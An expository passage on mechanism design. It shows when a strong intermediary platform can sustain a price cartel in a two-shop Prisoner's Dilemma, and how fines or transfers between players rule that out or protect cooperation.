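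Suppose the players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma are two shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. A weak intermediary can't sustain high prices, because each shop would do better to leave and charge less. A strong one can, because a shop that leaves is guaranteed only 1, while one that stays gets 3. A platform acting as a strong intermediary could therefore keep prices high even though charging low prices is a dominant strategy in this game.

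Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg proved that a strong intermediary can bring about only one outcome exactly when each player's payoffs can be rescaled so that some outcome has a higher total than every other, and each player can guarantee itself at least its payoff from that outcome by its own action. Under any other plan, at least one player would get less than it can guarantee itself, so it would refuse to take part.

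In the example, a fine of 2.1 on each shop that keeps its price high is enough. Two high-priced shops then get 0.9 each. If only one keeps its price high, it gets −2.1 and the other gets 4, a total of 1.9. Two low-priced shops still get 1 each, and either shop can secure at least that much by setting a low price. No plan with high prices can give both shops at least 1, even if they take turns charging the high price. With a fine of only 1, two high-priced shops would still get 2 each, and the platform could keep the cartel together.

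A designer can use the same calculation to protect cooperation. Under the earlier contract, a lone defector transfers 1.1 to its partner, which makes cooperation dominant but guarantees a cooperator only 1.1. A platform with bad motives and the power to punish could hold both agents close to that level. If the transfer is 3, each agent can guarantee itself 3 by cooperating, and mutual cooperation is the only outcome left.
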